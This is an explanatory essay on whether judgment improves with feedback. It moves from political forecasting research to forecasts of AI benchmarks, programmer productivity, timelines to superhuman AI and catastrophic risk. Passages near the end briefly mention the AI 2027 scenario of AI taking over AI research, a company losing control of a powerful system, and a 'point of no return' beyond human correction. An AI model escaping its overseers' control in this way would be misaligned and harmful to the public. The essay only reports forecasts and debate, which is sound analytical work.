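Kahneman and Klein argued that long-term political forecasting has almost no validity. They relied on a 2005 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which professionals estimated the chances of political and economic events up to five years ahead. They reported that highly educated experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers, and took this to suggest that the task itself was impossible. To illustrate, they asked their own readers to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, which would have made the twentieth century very different in ways nobody can specify.

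The conclusion goes further than the evidence. Experts and newspaper readers may do equally well because neither can predict anything, or because both use the same widely known facts. Tetlock has since objected that reviewers often exaggerated how badly his experts did. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues add that the 2005 study had no data on whether forecasting becomes futile beyond three to five years.

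Later tournaments tested shorter forecasts under much better conditions for learning. Starting in 2011, a research agency of the US intelligence community ran a contest between university teams. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped run, won. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 of its forecasters over two years and 199 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a certain date. Questions stayed open for 109 days on average, and forecasters received updated accuracy scores each time one closed.

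The project used Brier scores, which add up the squared gaps between the probabilities someone gave and what happened. A forecaster who gives a 75% chance to an event that then occurs scores (1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The forecasters averaged 0.30, compared with the 0.53 they would have scored by giving every outcome the same probability.

The same forecasters kept doing well, which is better evidence of skill than beating blind guesses. Mellers and colleagues identified the 100 best and 100 worst forecasters after the first 25 questions. The two groups stayed more than half a standard deviation apart over the remaining questions, which luck alone would not produce.

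The project also put its top 2% into elite teams of "superforecasters". According to *Book Review* (2016), the blog Slate Star Codex's review of Tetlock's later book, about 70% of them kept that status the next year. Having better colleagues on the elite teams may explain some of this. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes a report that the project beat a prediction market of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25 to 30%. Intelligence analysts were on Shanteau's list of poor performers, so a profession's place on that list may partly reflect how its members work and what feedback they get.

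Training helped too. The project randomly assigned some forecasters to a course on probabilistic reasoning that took no more than an hour. It taught them, for example, to start from how often similar events had happened. In each of four years, they scored 6% to 12% better than untrained forecasters.

It is less clear how much people learned from the feedback itself. Forecasters who returned for another year did not do significantly better than newcomers, so the lasting differences between people may come more from ability, knowledge and effort than from practice with scores. Most forecasts were also deliberate judgments that people researched and revised, so the tournaments are better evidence of whether political events are predictable than of whether anyone should trust a quick impression of them. But they show that people can forecast politics with skill when the penalties for error are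 light. Participants were paid the same regardless of accuracy, and the main reward for doing well was a place on a leaderboard.

None of this reaches Kahneman and Klein's claim about the long term, since most questions closed within months. The 2024 study by Tetlock and colleagues comes closer. In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock had asked small groups of specialists and other well-educated forecasters which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast changes to national borders. By 2022, the researchers could score all the answers, this time on a scale from 0 to 1:

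| Topic | Specialists' average error | Non-specialists' average error |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Changes to borders | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation clearly beat non-specialists, although they spent only about a minute on each country. They also beat a rule that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. Specialists in border disputes had no advantage over non-specialists, but both groups beat the equivalent rule.

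This is enough to reject the claim that long-term political forecasting always fails, but it does not show that experts are generally good at it. Just 15 of the forecasters counted as proliferation specialists, and only three countries changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and describe their questions as easy and the period as placid.

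The proliferation specialists also cannot have learned from feedback on earlier 25-year forecasts, since few people make enough of those in a lifetime. One possible explanation, from Larrick and Feiler, is that people can learn from what a whole field has worked out, as medical students do when they learn treatments based on thousands of past studies before they see patients. This loosens Kahneman and Klein's second condition, because some of the opportunity to learn can come from other people's experience. But a field can also pass on its mistakes, as doctors did with bloodletting for centuries.

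### What to do when the conditions fail

When cues are weak but there are many similar cases, Kahneman and Klein recommend using a formula. Lenders have largely replaced loan officers' judgments with formulas, and they credit this change with making decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. A formula needs a reliable measure of success and conditions stable enough that it won't soon become obsolete. Someone also has to keep checking it, which is difficult because people become less vigilant when decisions are automated.

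Many important decisions have few similar cases to compare them with. For these, both men favour Klein's premortem, a short exercise for a team about to adopt a plan. The leader asks everyone to imagine that the plan has already failed badly. Each person spends two minutes writing down why, and then the group goes round the table collecting the reasons. The exercise lets team members look clever for raising doubts they would normally keep to themselves.

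The premortem draws on 1989 research in which people thought of more criticisms when told an outcome was certain. This supports the claim that premortems produce more objections, but not that they lead to better decisions. Kahneman told McKinsey that he expected most premortems to improve a plan slightly without stopping it, and he liked them because they take so little effort.

Kahneman and Klein still disagree about checklists. Klein accepts them for repetitive tasks such as preparing an aircraft for take-off, but thinks ambiguous situations call for expertise that a list cannot supply. Kahneman thinks people need checklists most in ambiguous situations, because they become overconfident there. Larrick and Feiler describe a study of skin diseases that gives Klein some support. Trainee doctors made better diagnoses when they read a list of the visible features before looking at a photograph,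 but experienced doctors did worse with the list than when they examined the photograph in their own way. However, the list included irrelevant features, so a shorter and better one might not have done the same harm.

Hogarth's guidelines are meant to improve the intuition itself. His main advice was to seek out missing feedback, as the shop manager does by starting to record unmet demand. He also suggested interrupting automatic reactions when there is reason to doubt them, and practising scientific habits, such as looking for evidence against a hunch, until they become automatic. The Good Judgment training provides some indirect support for the last suggestion. It taught similar habits and improved people's forecasts, but nobody tested whether the habits had become intuitive.

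## Can judgment about AI progress be learned from feedback?

Some questions about AI resemble those in the Good Judgment tournaments, with a clear answer within months. Others will get a single answer years from now, or none. Hogarth drew his examples from medicine, business and everyday life, so applying his terms to AI extends his theory and is not something he tested. The theory suggests sorting judgments about AI by the feedback that each one gets:

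| Judgment | When feedback arrives | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| What AI models will score on tests next year | Within a year | The pace of progress can change |
| Whether AI speeds up one's own work | The same day | Nobody sees how long the task would have taken without AI |
| When AI will surpass top experts | Once, perhaps years later | Early signs are open to interpretation |
| Whether AI will cause a catastrophe | Once or never | A quiet decade fits both a low risk and a fairly high one |

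### Next year's test scores

Researchers measure AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Someone who predicts a benchmark score soon finds out how far off they were, and the prediction has little effect on the result. Forecasters have often missed in the same direction, even though this looks like a kind learning structure.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject specialists for a tournament on long-range risks. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Google DeepMind's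 Gemini Deep Think reached it in July 2025.

Those forecasts score 1.91 and 1.67 on the Brier scale, where 2 is the worst possible. One such miss proves little, since about one in 43 events with a true chance of 2.3% will happen. Later forecasts are more informative because they show whether people corrected the error.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results of a survey about scores at the end of 2025. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) checks forecasts from the Institute's expert panel, which he joined in August 2025. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and superforecasters.

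| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | Survey median: 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | Survey median: 60% by end of 2025 | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

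The survey did well on mathematics, but its median forecast was about 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Todd's two benchmark forecasts were far too low, although he expected faster progress than most of the panel did.

The forecasts in these rows do not steadily improve. The survey's median respondent expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 and was right. Todd, forecasting later, expected only 32% by the end of 2026. But these were different people, so the difference is weak evidence of whether anyone learned. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* explains that the panel has only recently begun to repeat its earlier questions.

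Todd describes learning from his own forecasting errors. Progress sped up after 2024, but he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. He had treated it more like a rise from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes, and he reports that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. He is one person describing his own record, but he identifies specific errors that the feedback exposed.

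Other forecasters were still surprised in 2026. In February, the panel's median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters by 2028 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the two. The panel's other groups expected this later. Only months afterward, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Parity falls short of beating superforecasters, so the forecast may still turn out to be reasonable. Good Judgment also objects, in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that the Institute's summary of the February results differs from the full report.

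The lesson people draw depends on which forecasts they look at. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks what it considers the loudest public predictions. Of the five it had graded by September 2026, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal was correct. The other four overestimated how fast AI would progress, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who learned from the ledger would conclude that people overrate AI, the opposite of what they would conclude from the expert panel. Neither sample represents AI forecasts in general.

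Forecasters can also be good at one kind of AI question and poor at another. Todd and most others correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by late 2026, but underestimated what the models could do.

### How quickly a lesson can expire

People who watched AI fail at very hard mathematics in late 2024 were getting accurate feedback, but within two years that feedback had become a poor guide to what AI could do. According to Epoch AI, the best score on FrontierMath was 2% until OpenAI's o3 model raised it to 24%. Todd reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026.

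Experts made the same mistake over longer periods. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of those problems in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%.

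A changing environment can still be kind if people can learn how it changes, as they do with the seasons. AI progress has some pattern to learn. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, found that the horizon for 50% reliability had historically doubled about every 210 days. A forecaster who learned that rate would expect the horizon to grow about 3.3-fold in a year (2^(365/210)).

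But the rate changed too. Greenblatt put the doubling time at 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the horizon grows about 6.5-fold in a year, so a forecaster who had learned the historical trend perfectly would have predicted about half the actual horizon after one year.

Greenblatt's own error was in the opposite direction. He had seen good arguments for very fast progress in 2025, perhaps enough to bring the horizon to eight hours by August. Progress was faster than before but not that fast, and he revised his expectations. A kind structure allows this sort of correction. People can learn the trend well enough to make useful forecasts a few months ahead, but they have had only a few years to learn it, and it sped up during those years. They have had even less chance to learn to predict such changes.

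### Whether AI speeds up one's own work

Someone who uses AI at work gets feedback all day, but the feedback is incomplete. A programmer who finishes a task in an hour with AI does not see how long it would have taken without AI, just as an employer never sees how rejected applicants would have done in the job.

In 2025, METR supplied the missing comparison between working with and without AI. It recruited experienced open-source programmers and randomly decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. The programmers predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

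Domenic, one of the participants, notes that the trial covered 246 tasks and that the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 40%. The evidence that AI slowed people down is therefore not overwhelming, but the evidence that they misjudged its effect is much stronger, because the 20% saving they reported is far outside that range. They had worked both with and without AI and still got the direction of the effect wrong. They never did the same task twice, so they couldn't directly compare how long a task took with and without AI.

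People may undercount the time they spend checking AI's work. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes a study involving Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study found that AI saved scientists substantial time, but that they lost some of it checking the AI's output. It does not show that checking time caused the mistaken impressions in METR's trial.

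METR's result applied to the tools of early 2025. That August, METR began a new experiment with more programmers and newer tools, but many programmers were by then unwilling to work without AI. METR (2026) concluded that the data were unreliable and probably made AI look less helpful than it was, because the programmers who would have gained most from it may have been the most likely to stay away. Some commentators still reported that the follow-up had found an 18% gain in productivity. Bowley (2026) corrected this misreading in *METR's developer productivity research*.

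The programmers' refusal shows that they valued AI highly, but not how much time it saved them, because participants in the first trial had also felt faster. Their refusal also removed the comparison that would have shown this. As people rely more on AI, it becomes harder to find out what they would do without it.

Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers still differ widely. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compares METR's follow-up, which implied that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, with a survey in which staff at the AI company Anthropic reported an average of four times. The true difference between the two groups may be large, because Anthropic's staff are different people with different tools. But METR's first trial is a reason not to take the higher figure at face value.

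### When AI will surpass top experts

The AI Futures Project is a small research group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research. Its members publish their forecasts and revise them often, so readers can see how they respond to evidence.

Over 2025, the group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, pushed back his median date for AI that outperforms the best programmers at AI companies to 2029, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting company that worked on the scenario's timeline. He cited better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he then moved his median for a related milestone, the automation of coding, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026 the group barely changed its dates and said it was somewhat more confident.

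Less than three months later, it changed them sharply. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%.

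All of them now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasting group Sentinel similarly moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton, 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*).

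There is a good case that such revisions show learning. Lifland and colleagues had written down probabilities in advance, so they could see how badly the evidence fitted their model. They looked for the parts of the model that had caused the error, though they reached no firm conclusion. They had also moved their dates both earlier and later over the previous two years. If forecasters are using all their evidence, nobody should be able to predict which way their next revision will go, so forecasters who only move their dates earlier are probably reacting too slowly each time.

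Kokotajlo also has a longer record. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, he wrote an essay about what AI would be like in 2026. The interviewer in Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) calls it "frighteningly accurate". But people pay attention to that essay partly because it turned out well, and they have forgotten many others that did not.

One objection is that the forecasters only followed events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the November revisions went in the right direction but mostly made up for earlier failures to update. AI companies had already described how fast they were moving, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. He also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

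Both accounts may be partly right, but neither shows how accurate the new dates are. METR's estimate is evidence about the current pace of progress, and the forecasters still have to judge what will happen if that pace continues or increases. One of the forecasters' methods extrapolates from staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work, a kind of judgment that was unreliable in METR's first trial. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates may be too optimistic and use several other methods, most of which also point to 2027. The methods share much of the same evidence, so their agreement is less reassuring than if they were independent.

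### Whether AI will cause a catastrophe

Estimates of catastrophic risk differ even more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of 25% over the next few decades with experts' estimates of 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. The figures do not all refer to the same event, but they are far enough apart to imply very different policies.

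Waiting will do little to show who is right. Suppose one person puts the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 2% and another puts it at 25%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the first person will have given that outcome a 98% chance and the second 75%, a ratio of about 1.3 to 1. An observer who began by thinking both equally likely to be right would, after more than two decades of feedback, be only 57% confident in the lower estimate.

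In its check of the 2022 tournament, the Institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the 38 questions that had settled and their beliefs about long-range risks. The best short-range forecasters did not share a view of those risks that others could adopt on trust. Only some of the 38 questions were about AI, so a larger set of settled AI questions might still reveal a link.

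If the catastrophe were human extinction, the record would be even less informative because of survivorship bias. Nobody would be alive to record an extinction, so people will always look back on a history without one, however high the risk was.

### What a wrong forecast costs

A commentator who is wrong about AI mostly risks embarrassment. When the AI Futures Project's dates moved later, Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, mocked the scenario and reported that a White House adviser was angry about having believed it. Some of the criticism was inaccurate. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* points out that several newspapers compared the group's old most likely date with a new median, the date by which it saw a 50% chance. These can differ by years even if the forecast hasn't changed. Such criticism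 may teach commentators to avoid naming dates, which would leave them with less feedback.

A forecaster in a tournament faces a mild, well-defined penalty for a mistake. Giving the Olympiad gold medal a 2.3% chance was close to the worst possible answer, but across 38 questions it would add only about 0.05 to an average Brier score. The forecaster can see the error, adjust and try again.

A wrong forecast can do far more harm when a laboratory or government acts on it, and much of that harm falls on other people. If a company trains a powerful system that it wrongly believes it can control, the public shares the consequences. Like the typhoid doctor, the company might see only success until the harm is done.

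People can learn from their own errors only if they see the result and get another chance, which an irreversible error rules out. Others can sometimes still learn from it, as aircraft designers do from crashes that killed the pilots. But Mowshowitz describes a possible "point of no return", after which human decisions could no longer change how events unfold. If an error took everyone past that point, nobody could apply the lesson.

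Feedback on caution can also be hard to interpret. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or substantially slow the development of their most advanced systems. If the companies did so and no catastrophe followed, observers could not tell whether the delay had prevented one or had needlessly held back useful technology. A government can end a pause it comes to regret, but it cannot recover the lost time.

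Mowshowitz therefore objects to any plan that depends on getting the date right, whether it assumes superhuman AI is many years away or relies entirely on its arriving in 2027.
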